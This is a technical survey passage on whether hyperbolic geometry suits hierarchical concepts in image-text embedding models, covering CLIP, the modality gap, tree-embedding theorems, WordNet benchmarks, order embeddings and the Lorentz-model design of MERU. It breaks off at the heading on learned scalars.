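# Hyperbolic and other non-Euclidean geometries for hierarchical image-text concepts

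## Image-text embeddings and concept hierarchies

An image-text embedding model is a pair of neural networks that turn images and text into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space, so that a photograph and a sentence describing it end up close together. The best-known such model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The concepts these models handle form hierarchies. For example, every labrador is a dog, and every dog is an animal. Several research groups have proposed moving image-text embeddings from CLIP's space into hyperbolic space, which has negative curvature, arguing that it suits hierarchies better. Judging this proposal requires knowing what CLIP's embeddings look like and what "hierarchy" means, since the literature uses the word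 for two different things.

### How CLIP works

CLIP has separate encoders for images and texts, which share no weights. Both produce vectors of the same dimension, often 512, and CLIP divides each vector by its length. Every embedding therefore has length one, and only its direction carries information. CLIP compares an image embedding x with a text embedding y by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which equals the dot product x · y because both vectors have length one.

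OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million image-text pairs with a contrastive loss, a training objective that brings matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. A batch of N pairs allows N correct combinations and N² − N incorrect ones. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the image-to-text half of the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

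The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image i among the N captions in the batch. The text-to-image half is the same with images and captions swapped, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. CLIP learns it during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01. If one caption has a cosine similarity 0.1 higher than another's, it gets about four times the probability at τ = 0.07, and about 22,000 times at τ = 0.01.

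The loss has no term for generality. It treats every caption in the batch except the image's own as wrong, including captions that also describe the image accurately. If one photograph in the batch has the caption "my labrador" and another has "a dog", training pushes the labrador's photograph away from "a dog".

A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), embeds the sentences, and assigns each image to the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. The sentence embeddings act as the weight vectors of a linear classifier, and each one's dot product with the image embedding is the score for that category. CLIP's image encoder is also used in language models that accept images, where, according to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), it has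 arguably become the default vision component.

Images and texts are more separated in the shared space than the training objective might suggest. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 images and their captions and found that the images occupy one region and the texts another, which they called the modality gap. The centre of the images lay 0.82 from the centre of the texts, a large distance for vectors of length one. They traced the gap to random initialisation, which confines each encoder's outputs to a different narrow cone of directions, and argued that the contrastive loss then preserves it.

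Later work disputes that account. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on two distorted views of the same handwritten digits. The outputs overlapped at first but separated immediately at a temperature of 0.01, so the loss can create a gap even when initialisation does not. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs and an information bias in the training data, and notes that narrowing the gap after training can make a model perform worse. The gap complicates the study of hierarchy because captions are usually more general than the images they describe. A measurement that seems to separate general from specific concepts may only be separating texts from images.

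### Linear probes and linear features

The linear probe is one of the basic tools of interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal vectors encode. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict a label from the vector h produced by a layer of a trained network. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network, which is why they compared probes to thermometers. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so the error fell because deeper layers made the information easier for a linear classifier to use.

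A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. It may have failed because of the choice of label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on Othello moves. Linear probes that classified the piece on a square as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified it as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

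The idea behind such tools is that networks store concepts as directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims. Under linear representation, a vector is a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature, weighted by how strongly each feature is present:

$$f = \sum_i z_i a_i$$

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that some probe vector bᵢ has a dot product with f that recovers zᵢ to within a small error. A network can represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible. If at most k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), whereas a linear decoder needs a number that grows roughly with k².

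Much practical work depends on both claims. If concepts are directions, researchers can read and steer a model with linear algebra, as *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) points out. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) fits linear maps from other vision models into CLIP's space and uses averaged caption embeddings as concept vectors, which makes it possible to interpret models trained without text. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild each embedding from a few directions out of a large learned set, also treat concepts as directions. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained them on CLIP and three other models. Almost every direction they found was active only for images or only for texts, but many were nearly perpendicular to the modality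 gap and so could still carry meaning across it.

It is unclear how far to trust the assumption. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circles in which language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) shows similar smooth shapes for ages, temperatures and colours. The weak version is so hard to refute that it gives little information about any particular feature. There is also a problem with measurement, because Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders on vision models did not correlate with one another. The claim that hierarchy is a linear feature of CLIP therefore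 needs its own evidence.

### Two kinds of hierarchy

The more familiar hierarchy is the taxonomy, which links concepts by "is a" relations: a labrador is a dog, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. The standard source is WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into a single entry and links each noun entry to more general ones, up to a common root, "entity". Some branches, particularly in biology, reach fifteen levels. An entry may have several parents ("dog" is under both "canine" and "domestic animal"), so WordNet is not strictly a tree, though studies of embeddings often simplify it to one. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) make this simplification in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. They also note that people may correctly caption the same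 photograph of a labrador "labrador", "dog", "mammal" or "animal", which matters for training.

The other hierarchy orders descriptions by how much detail they give. *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* (Desai, Nickel and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the hyperbolic model MERU, illustrates it with a photograph of a cat and a dog in a street. The phrase "exhausted doggo" is at the top, the caption "a cat and a dog playing in the street" is below it, and the photograph, which shows more than either text mentions, is at the bottom. None of these steps is taxonomic, since a street scene with a cat and a dog is not a type of dog. A longer description is not always more specific taxonomically either. For example, "labrador" is more specific than "an animal of some kind".

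Papers often don't distinguish between the two kinds of hierarchy. *ARGENT* (2026) gives as examples of hierarchical order both that a cat is a type of animal and that a crop showing only the cat is more generic than the full picture of a cat and a dog. Both examples fit the broad notion of a visual-semantic hierarchy, which orders texts and images from general to specific so that a general text is true of everything below it. But success on one kind does not ensure success on the other. A model could learn to place images below their captions but fail to place "dog" above "labrador", because those two texts seldom appear together in its training pairs.

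### Entailment and the limits of similarity

Both hierarchies are based on entailment. In ordinary logic, the specific statement entails the general one, so "this is a labrador" entails "this is a dog". Much of the hyperbolic literature uses the word in the opposite direction, so that the text "dog" entails all images that contain dogs. The ordering is the same under either usage. If a ⪰ b means "a is at least as general as b", the taxonomy gives animal ⪰ dog and dog ⪰ labrador.

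Mathematically, this is a partial order, which means it is reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric. Reflexivity means that every concept is at least as general as itself. Transitivity means that if animal ⪰ dog and dog ⪰ labrador, then animal ⪰ labrador. Antisymmetry means that if dog ⪰ labrador and labrador ⪰ dog both held, the two would be the same concept. Only dog ⪰ labrador holds, because a corgi is a dog but not a labrador. Antisymmetry applies to concepts and not to wordings, since different wordings such as "Labrador" and "Labrador retriever" can describe exactly the same things. WordNet handles this by giving synonyms one entry. The order is partial because some concepts can't be ranked against each other. For example, neither labrador nor corgi is more general than the other.

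Cosine similarity lacks two properties of the "is a" relation in a concept hierarchy, asymmetry and transitivity. Because cos(dog, labrador) equals cos(labrador, dog), the value cannot be used to tell which concept is more general. High similarity is also not transitive. If "animal" and "dog" are 40° apart, and "labrador" is another 40° from "dog" in the same direction, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.77, but "animal" and "labrador", which are 80° apart, have a cosine of only 0.17.

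Representing a hierarchy requires an asymmetric quantity that shows which of two concepts is more general. Most hyperbolic models use a version of embedding length, with general concepts near the origin and specific ones further out. CLIP can't use length because it normalises all its embeddings to the same length. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that simply moving CLIP's finished embeddings into hyperbolic space puts them all at the same distance from the origin, leaving only their angles to tell concepts apart. CLIP could still encode generality in the directions of its embeddings, since an embedding's position along a particular axis, or its angle to a chosen reference point, gives each concept a value that can be ranked.

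### Flat, spherical and hyperbolic space

In Euclidean (flat) space, the geometry taught in school, parallel lines stay the same distance apart and the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. On a sphere, which has positive curvature, lines that start out parallel converge, as meridians do toward the poles, and the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. Hyperbolic space has negative curvature, so lines that start out parallel move apart, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and the circumference of a circle grows much faster than its radius. A small piece of hyperbolic space looks roughly like a saddle or the frilled edge of a lettuce leaf. The number of branches in a tree also grows rapidly with depth, which makes hyperbolic space attractive for storing hierarchies.

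CLIP's embeddings all have length one, so they lie on a sphere. Papers commonly call CLIP "Euclidean", including Desai and colleagues', which Chou and Alam (2024) found curious in *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*. The label is somewhat understandable, because the sphere sits inside a flat space and linear probes work in that space without regard to the sphere. Chou and Alam also observe that cosine similarity does not correspond to a proper distance. In the example above, one minus the cosine is 0.23 for each 40° step but 0.83 for the whole 80°, so the direct route is longer than the two steps combined. The angle is a proper distance on the sphere, but training with it instead of the cosine made no difference in Chou and Alam's experiments.

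A hyperbolic model differs from CLIP in its curvature and in letting the lengths of embeddings vary, so a gain over CLIP in experiments could come from either change. A Euclidean model whose embedding lengths can also vary is the better comparison.

Whether a model encodes hierarchy, whether linear tools can recover it, and whether representing it requires curved space are separate questions. A model encodes hierarchy if some method can recover from its embeddings that "dog" stands above "labrador". Even if linear tools cannot recover the hierarchy, representing it may not require curved space. For example, the days of the week form a circle in a language model's flat vector space, and no single direction captures that circle. Training a model in hyperbolic space also would not by itself prevent a linear probe from recovering its hierarchy.

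## Why hyperbolic space is thought to suit hierarchies

The argument for hyperbolic space assumes that concepts form a tree, with the most general at the root and the most specific at the leaves. The number of nodes in a tree grows exponentially with depth. Volume in flat space grows only polynomially with distance from a central point, whereas in hyperbolic space it grows exponentially. A hyperbolic space should therefore have enough room for a large tree with its root at the centre, while a flat space of the same dimension should not. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017) made this argument influential in machine learning, and Desai and colleagues later applied it to images and captions.

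### How trees and spaces grow

If every node in a tree has b children, level h contains bʰ nodes. With two children per node, level 10 has 1,024 nodes and level 20 has more than a million. Such a tree can be drawn on a flat sheet with the root at the centre and each level on a circle whose radius equals the depth. The circle for level 10 has a circumference of 2πr, or about 63 units, which leaves 0.06 units for each node. The circle for level 20 is only twice as long but holds about a thousand times as many nodes, so each gets about 0.0001 units.

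In a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, a circle of radius r has circumference 2π sinh r, where sinh r = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2. At r = 10 it is about 69,200 units, or 1,100 times the circumference in a flat plane, which leaves about 68 units for each of the 1,024 nodes. Far from the centre, the circumference doubles every 0.69 units, so a binary tree with levels only 0.69 units apart would still have about three units of circumference per node, however deep the tree.

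The same contrast holds in any fixed number of dimensions. Alvarado (2026), in *What Survives Composition?*, a survey of hyperbolic neural networks, compares how many points fit in a ball if they must stay a fixed distance apart and the radius grows in proportion to the depth h. In d flat dimensions the number grows no faster than hᵈ. In hyperbolic space with curvature −c, the volume of a ball of radius r grows roughly as

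$$e^{(d-1)\sqrt{c}\,r}$$

The curvature and the radius appear here only as the product √c · r. Quadrupling c has the same effect on the geometry as doubling every distance, so c alone does not determine how hyperbolic a set of points is. If √c · r is small, the space is almost flat. At curvature −1, for instance, the circumference of a circle of radius 0.2 is only 0.7% longer than that of a flat circle with the same radius.

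### Distances between branches

A good embedding of a tree also needs to preserve distances. In a tree, the only path between two leaves on different branches goes up to their last common ancestor and back down. If two leaves are each at distance r from the root, on separate branches, the tree distance between them is 2r. If a flat embedding places them at distance r from the root in perpendicular directions, the straight line between them bypasses the root and has length √2 · r, about 0.71 of the tree distance for any r.

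In hyperbolic space with curvature −1, two points at distances r and s from the origin, in directions that differ by an angle θ, are separated by a distance d given by

$$\cosh d = \cosh r \cosh s - \sinh r \sinh s \cos\theta$$

For perpendicular leaves at equal distances, this reduces to cosh d = cosh² r. The table gives d as a fraction of the tree distance.

| Distance r from the root | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
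|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Hyperbolic space, curvature −1 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The fraction approaches 1 in hyperbolic space because the shortest path between the leaves is never more than about 0.69 units shorter than the path through the root, whereas in flat space the saving is 0.59r and grows with r. The hyperbolic saving is limited because the shortest path bends towards the root. Its midpoint is never more than 0.88 units from the root, however far out the leaves are.

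The distance between leaves also depends on the angle between them. A node with many children has to fit them into narrower angles, at least in the plane, and the direct path between leaves 10° apart can be up to 4.9 units shorter than the path of length 2r through the origin. At r = 5, their distance is 0.51 of the tree distance, still far better than the flat value of 0.09. Alvarado points out that this maximum reduction has a counterpart in trees, where half the difference between 2r and the distance between two leaves is the depth of their last common ancestor. By this measure, leaves 10° apart behave as if their branches separated 2.4 units from the root, and perpendicular leaves as if theirs separated after 0.35 units. Far from the origin, angles therefore encode where branches divide, and distance from the origin encodes depth.

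Hyperbolic space offers no such benefit near the origin, where its distances match flat ones to two decimal places. A model benefits only if it places its embeddings far enough from the origin, but Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* that the image-text models they trained remain in the nearly flat region.

### What the theorems guarantee

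Mathematicians measure the quality of such an embedding by its distortion, the largest factor by which it stretches any distance multiplied by the largest factor by which it shrinks any distance. A distortion of 1 means all distances are correct up to a common scale.

*Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane* (Sarkar, 2011) proves that any finite tree can be embedded in the hyperbolic plane with distortion below 1 + ε, for any positive ε. Starting at the root, the construction gives each of a node's children its own range of directions, with gaps between the ranges, and lengthens all the edges by the same factor. A direct route between two points can be shorter than the path through the tree, but the gaps limit how much it saves at each node, so if the edges are long enough, the saving is a negligible part of the path.

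The edges may have to be very long. In a binary tree with gaps of 60° between neighbouring ranges, Sarkar's proof limits the saving to 2.6 units per node. Guaranteeing a distortion below 1.1 then requires edges of about 29 units, so a tree ten levels deep extends about 290 units from its root. Storing positions that far out takes high precision. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2018) shows that representing a hyperbolic distance of d requires about d bits, because the number of points a computer must distinguish grows exponentially with d. This tree would therefore need several hundred bits per point, while two ordinary 32-bit coordinates provide 64. The paper also proves that for any embedding in the hyperbolic plane, the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to the tree's longest path and to 1/ε.

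*Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) proved that every tree with n nodes and edges of equal length can be embedded in a flat plane with a distortion of at most a constant times √n. This bound is weak for large trees, but it improves greatly with more dimensions. Bourgain proved in 1986 that a complete binary tree of depth k has a distortion of at least a constant times √(log k) in flat space, however many dimensions are available; *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees* (Linial and Saks, 2002) gives a short proof. Matoušek later showed that no tree needs much more distortion than this, because any tree with n nodes can be embedded in flat space with a distortion of at most a constant times √(log log n) if the number of dimensions is unlimited.

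So flat space cannot match Sarkar's result for arbitrarily large trees, but its disadvantage grows very slowly. Going from the 82,115 nouns in WordNet to a trillion concepts would multiply √n by about 3,500 but increase √(log log n) by only 17%. These theorems prove that good embeddings exist, but not that training will find one or that a network can learn to place a new photograph correctly within it.

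### The WordNet comparison

Nickel and Kiela tested the argument by learning a vector for each noun in WordNet. They used the Poincaré ball, which represents hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius one by making distances grow without limit towards the boundary. Their data paired each noun with all its ancestors, giving 743,241 related pairs. Training moved related nouns closer together than randomly chosen unrelated ones. A very general noun is related to thousands of others, and a point near the centre of the ball can be close to all of them while they remain far from one another.

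The test of how well the vectors reproduced WordNet was whether each noun's related nouns were closer to it than its unrelated ones. The score, mean average precision, is 100% if the related nouns are always closer. With five dimensions, hyperbolic embeddings scored 82.3% and flat ones 2.4%. Even with 200 dimensions, the flat embeddings reached only 16.8%, against 87% for the hyperbolic ones.

The Euclidean results were misleading. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, repeated the experiment with Nickel and Kiela's released code and tuned the learning rate separately for each geometry. The table shows mean average precision in percent.

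| Embedding | 5 dimensions | 20 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, as Nickel and Kiela reported | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Flat, length at most 1 (Bansal and Benton) | 2.4 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| Flat, any length (Bansal and Benton) | 2.7 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| Poincaré ball (Bansal and Benton) | 85.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

With 50 dimensions, flat embeddings of unrestricted length roughly matched hyperbolic ones, and with 200 they did better. They also ranked the correct noun higher, at position 1.8 on average with 50 dimensions, compared with 4.9 for hyperbolic embeddings. Limiting the flat embeddings' length to 1 reproduced the low scores from 2017. Nickel and Kiela attributed those scores to a regularisation method they had used, which Bansal and Benton suspect confined the flat vectors to a unit ball. Flat space doesn't need this limit, but the Poincaré ball does because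 its boundary represents infinity.

Limiting embeddings to a unit ball probably hurts partly because of the training loss. Nickel and Kiela's loss weights each candidate by the exponential of minus the squared distance. Inside a unit ball, the squared distance cannot exceed 4, so a related noun can get at most 55 times the weight of an unrelated one. CLIP's embeddings all have length one, but its low temperature lets small differences in angle produce much larger ratios. The unit-ball results therefore don't necessarily mean that CLIP cannot represent WordNet well.

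Bansal and Benton overturned only part of the original paper. Hyperbolic embeddings do have a very large advantage with 20 or fewer dimensions. Bansal and Benton also tested only how well the embeddings reproduce known relations. Nickel and Kiela had also hidden some relations from training and tried to predict them, scoring 85.5% with hyperbolic and 49.0% with flat embeddings at 200 dimensions. Bansal and Benton could not repeat that test because its code was not available. The flat baseline in that test may have had the same handicap, but Bansal and Benton's experiments don't show whether it did.

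### An order without curvature

Nickel and Kiela's embeddings order concepts by their distance from the origin. Two years earlier, Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, had built the order directly into a flat space. Their vectors have no negative coordinates, and a concept a is at least as general as b if none of its coordinates is larger:

$$a \succeq b \iff a_i \le b_i \text{ for every } i$$

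The origin is then the most general concept. This rule is automatically transitive and antisymmetric, because the ordinary comparison of numbers is.

Flat space can represent a tree if it has enough dimensions. Give each edge of the tree its own coordinate, and set a concept's coordinate to 1 if the edge lies on its path from the root, and to 0 otherwise. With four edges, "animal" might be (1, 0, 0, 0), "dog" (1, 1, 0, 0), "labrador" (1, 1, 1, 0) and "corgi" (1, 1, 0, 1). The coordinates put animal above dog and dog above both breeds, but neither breed above the other. The squared distance between any two concepts equals their tree distance, which is 1 between "dog" and "labrador" and 2 between the two breeds. Ordinary distances are the square roots of these values, so this does not contradict Bourgain's theorem, but they still rank the nearest concepts in the same order as the tree does.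 However, this method needs n − 1 dimensions for a tree with n nodes. Vendrov and colleagues instead learned vectors with far fewer dimensions.

Training requires a measure of how badly a pair breaks the rule. For a general concept a and a specific concept b, Vendrov and colleagues used

$$E(a,b) = \lVert \max(0,\, a - b) \rVert^2$$

which adds up the squares of all the amounts by which a's coordinates exceed b's. It is zero when the order holds. They trained 50-dimensional vectors on WordNet and tested whether the model could tell 4,000 hidden relations from false ones made by replacing one of the two concepts at random. The model was right 90.6% of the time. The same model with cosine similarity in place of the order penalty managed 84.2%. Simply applying transitivity to the known relations, with no learning at all, gave 88.2%, so the learned order added only 2.4 points to what logic already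 provided.

They also applied the method to photographs and captions from COCO, a standard dataset of captioned images, placing each caption above its photograph. The order penalty ranked a correct caption first among the captions of 1,000 images for 46.7% of photographs, compared with 45.4% for cosine similarity. Placing photographs above captions reduced the order penalty's figure to 11.2%. The direction of the order clearly affects this model's accuracy, although even the better direction brought only a small gain over cosine similarity, which is symmetric.

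In the COCO experiment, all embeddings had length one, as in CLIP. Two different vectors of the same length can never satisfy the rule exactly, because one would have to be at least as large in every coordinate and would therefore be longer. The model could still rank pairs by how badly they broke the rule, so it applied an asymmetric measure of generality to vectors that differed only in direction. But order embeddings did not become the standard approach. Desai and colleagues report that in their early experiments a contrastive loss based on distance was crucial for good classification and retrieval, so they added a separate loss for the order, based on entailment cones.

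### Do the premises hold for images?

The growth argument compares spaces with the same small number of dimensions, but image-text models typically use hundreds. In 512 flat dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. A ball of radius h has room for at least h⁵¹² points that are one unit or more apart, which is more than the number of nodes at level h of a tree with ten children per node, for every h from 2 to about 1,600. The deepest branches of WordNet have only about twenty levels. A 512-dimensional flat model is therefore not limited by a lack of room, although having enough room does not ensure that the distances between points are right.

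If saving dimensions were the main benefit of hyperbolic space, its advantage should grow as embeddings get smaller. Desai and colleagues tested this by keeping the trained encoders of CLIP and their hyperbolic model MERU fixed and retraining only the final layers to produce between 64 and 512 dimensions. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, MERU's lead in zero-shot accuracy grew from 0.4 points at 512 dimensions to 2.1 at 64. Its lead in how often the photograph matching a COCO caption appeared in the top five results hardly changed, from 0.9 points to 0.8. These differences are much smaller than those on WordNet at five dimensions. On WordNet, flat embeddings needed fewer than 64 dimensions to catch up. MERU's gains may also come from its variable embedding lengths rather than its curvature.

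Moreira, Costeira and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperbolic vs Euclidean Embeddings in Few-Shot Learning*, point out that it is hard to find a single image that stands for all birds, because any photograph of a bird shows a particular one. They conclude that images should act as the leaves of a taxonomy. In a balanced tree all leaves are at the same depth, so their distance from the origin would carry no information about the hierarchy.

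High dimensions push embeddings towards equal distance from the origin. Moreira and colleagues proved that the ratio of volume to surface area for a hyperbolic ball of radius r in d dimensions is at most r/d, so when d is large, almost all the volume is near the surface. Among points at equal distance from the origin, hyperbolic distance depends only on the angle between them. These points lie on a sphere, which is positively curved, and a Euclidean model with fixed-length embeddings can reproduce their arrangement.

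Their experiments tested this on few-shot classification, in which a model must recognise new categories from one or a few examples. Earlier studies had found a clear hyperbolic advantage, but their flat models used squared distances and let embedding lengths vary. With 1,024 dimensions and one example for each of five bird species, a flat model of that kind reached 55.6% accuracy, the better of two hyperbolic models reached 67.2%, and a flat model with fixed-length embeddings and ordinary distances reached 67.9%. All the embeddings in the hyperbolic model had moved to the largest radius the software allowed. On MiniImageNet, a more varied set of photographs, the hyperbolic model was slightly ahead with five examples per category, 70.8% to 70.5%. The earlier advantage had therefore come mostly from a weak flat baseline. These images had no captions, though, and in an image-text model, distance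 from the origin could still help to order the texts, which Desai and colleagues treat as the inner nodes of the tree.

The first premise, that concepts form a tree, is doubtful for captions and images. A photograph of a cat and a dog belongs below both "a cat" and "a dog", and neither text is above the other, whereas a node in a tree has only one parent. Order embeddings can place the photograph below both texts, at the point that takes the larger of their two values in each coordinate. Strongly curved space makes this harder, because the curvature that keeps separate branches apart also keeps the photograph away from texts that describe it. Suppose that the two texts lie in perpendicular directions, 5 units from the origin, and that photographs lie 6 units out. A photograph of a cat alone can be 1 unit from "a cat". A photograph of both animals must be at least 45° away from one of the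 texts, so its distance from that text is at least 9.1 units at curvature −1, compared with 4.3 in flat space.

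## Placing images and text on a hyperboloid

MERU (Desai et al., 2023) was the first large image-text model with hyperbolic embeddings. It is essentially CLIP with a different final stage. MERU maps the encoders' output vectors onto a hyperbolic surface and compares points by their distance along it, whereas CLIP normalises the vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. MERU also adds an entailment loss, which penalises an image embedding that lies outside a cone-shaped region defined by its caption. Later hyperbolic image-text models have mostly kept this design.

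### The Lorentz model

Several coordinate systems can describe the same hyperbolic space. The WordNet embeddings of 2017 used the Poincaré ball. The denominator in its distance formula approaches zero near the boundary of the ball, which causes numerical errors. To avoid these errors, Nickel and Kiela (2018) switched to the Lorentz model in *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry*, and their embeddings improved, especially in low dimensions. MERU also uses the Lorentz model.

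The Lorentz model represents an n-dimensional hyperbolic space as a curved surface in n + 1 dimensions. Each point x has n space coordinates and one time coordinate, names that come from the theory of relativity. The Lorentzian inner product of two points resembles the ordinary dot product, but subtracts the time term:

$$\langle x, y\rangle_{\mathcal{L}} = x_{\text{space}} \cdot y_{\text{space}} - x_{\text{time}}\, y_{\text{time}}$$

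For curvature −c, the surface consists of all points with a positive time coordinate that satisfy

$$\langle x, x\rangle_{\mathcal{L}} = -\frac{1}{c}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad x_{\text{time}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{c} + \lVert x_{\text{space}}\rVert^2}$$

With two space coordinates, this surface is an infinitely wide bowl, one half of a two-sheeted hyperboloid. The lowest point of the bowl is the origin of the hyperbolic space, where the space coordinates are all zero and the time coordinate is 1/√c. The time coordinate of any other point can be computed from its space coordinates, so 512 numbers are enough to specify a 512-dimensional MERU embedding. The length of the vector of space coordinates is the spatial norm, ρ, which increases with distance from the origin.

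The picture of a bowl is slightly misleading, because a bowl in ordinary space has positive curvature. The surface is hyperbolic only because the minus sign in the inner product changes how lengths are measured on it. The shortest path between two points along the surface, called a geodesic, has length

$$d(x, y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\,\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(-c\,\langle x, y\rangle_{\mathcal{L}}\right)$$

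where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine, cosh.

### The exponential map

The encoders output ordinary flat vectors, which do not lie on this surface. MERU treats each output vector v as lying in the tangent space at the origin, the flat space that touches the bowl at its lowest point. The exponential map then carries v onto the surface by starting at the origin, setting off in the direction of v, and following the surface for a distance equal to the length of v. If that length is r, the resulting point is

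$$x_{\text{space}} = \frac{\sinh(\sqrt{c}\,r)}{\sqrt{c}\,r}\,v, \qquad x_{\text{time}} = \frac{\cosh(\sqrt{c}\,r)}{\sqrt{c}}$$

The map preserves every vector's direction and distance from the origin but changes the distances between vectors that point in different directions. Similarly, some flat maps of the Earth centred on the North Pole show the correct direction and distance from the pole to every city, but they make the distances between cities too long because the Earth's curvature is positive. A hyperbolic surface has negative curvature, so the flat distances are too short.

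For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and have length 1. At c = 1, sinh 1 is 1.175 and cosh 1 is 1.543, so the map sends the first vector to a point with space coordinates (1.175, 0) and time coordinate 1.543, and the second to (0, 1.175) with the same time coordinate. The space parts are still perpendicular, so they contribute nothing to the inner product, which is −1.543², or −2.381. The distance between the two points is arcosh 2.381, about 1.51. The table repeats the calculation for c = 0.1, the lowest value that MERU's training allows.

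| | Flat space | c = 0.1 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space coordinates of the first point | (1, 0) | (1.017, 0) | (1.175, 0) |
| Space coordinates of the second point | (0, 1) | (0, 1.017) | (0, 1.175) |
| Time coordinate of both points | none | 3.322 | 1.543 |
| −c times the inner product | none | 1.103 | 2.381 |
| Distance | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.51 |

The hyperbolic distance exceeds the flat one by 7% at c = 1 but by only 0.8% at c = 0.1. This matters because MERU starts training at c = 1 with vectors of about this length, whereas the released models ended up at c = 0.1, according to *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026).

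### Ordinary encoders

Everything before the exponential map is an ordinary neural network. The image encoder is a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder uses the same 12-layer transformer as CLIP and reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). A linear layer then turns each encoder's output into a vector of the chosen dimension, usually 512. Byrman and colleagues point out that the exponential map is the only place where curvature enters the network.

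Other researchers build networks with hyperbolic layers. *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks* (2026), for example, proposes a linear layer that operates within the Lorentz model. Curvature can affect every stage of processing in such a network, whereas in MERU it can affect the encoders only indirectly, through the training signal.

The exponential map has an exact inverse, the logarithmic map, which recovers the flat vector v from the point on the surface. Any information in the hyperbolic embedding is therefore also in v, so researchers can interpret MERU by applying linear probes and other standard tools to v.

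Desai and colleagues trained linear probes on the image encoders' output before the final linear layer. With the largest encoder, CLIP's features gave higher accuracy than MERU's on all 19 datasets. The largest gap was on a set of texture photographs, where CLIP reached 75.7% and MERU 70.9%. Hyperbolic training therefore did not make these features more useful to a linear classifier. However, the probes tested ordinary category labels, so they do not measure how well either encoder represents a hierarchy.

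### The contrastive loss

MERU uses CLIP's contrastive loss but replaces the cosine similarity x · y with the negative geodesic distance, −d(x, y). A perfect match has a similarity of 0, and all other pairs have negative similarities, with no lower limit. MERU's total loss is the contrastive loss plus 0.2 times the entailment loss.

Replacing the cosine with a distance would change training even in flat space. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and two captions are 10° and 20° from an image. Their cosines with the image are 0.985 and 0.940, and their flat distances from it are 0.17 and 0.35. At a temperature of 0.07, the closer caption gets about twice the probability of the other if pairs are scored by cosine, but about 12 times if they are scored by distance. Scoring by distance could therefore account for part of any difference between MERU and CLIP, as could MERU's curvature and variable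 embedding lengths.

After training, MERU retrieves images or captions by ranking candidates by their Lorentzian inner product with the query. For a fixed c, distance always falls as the inner product rises, so ranking by distance would give the same order. In zero-shot classification with several sentences per category, MERU averages the sentences' flat vectors, then applies the exponential map to the average.

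### The learned scalars

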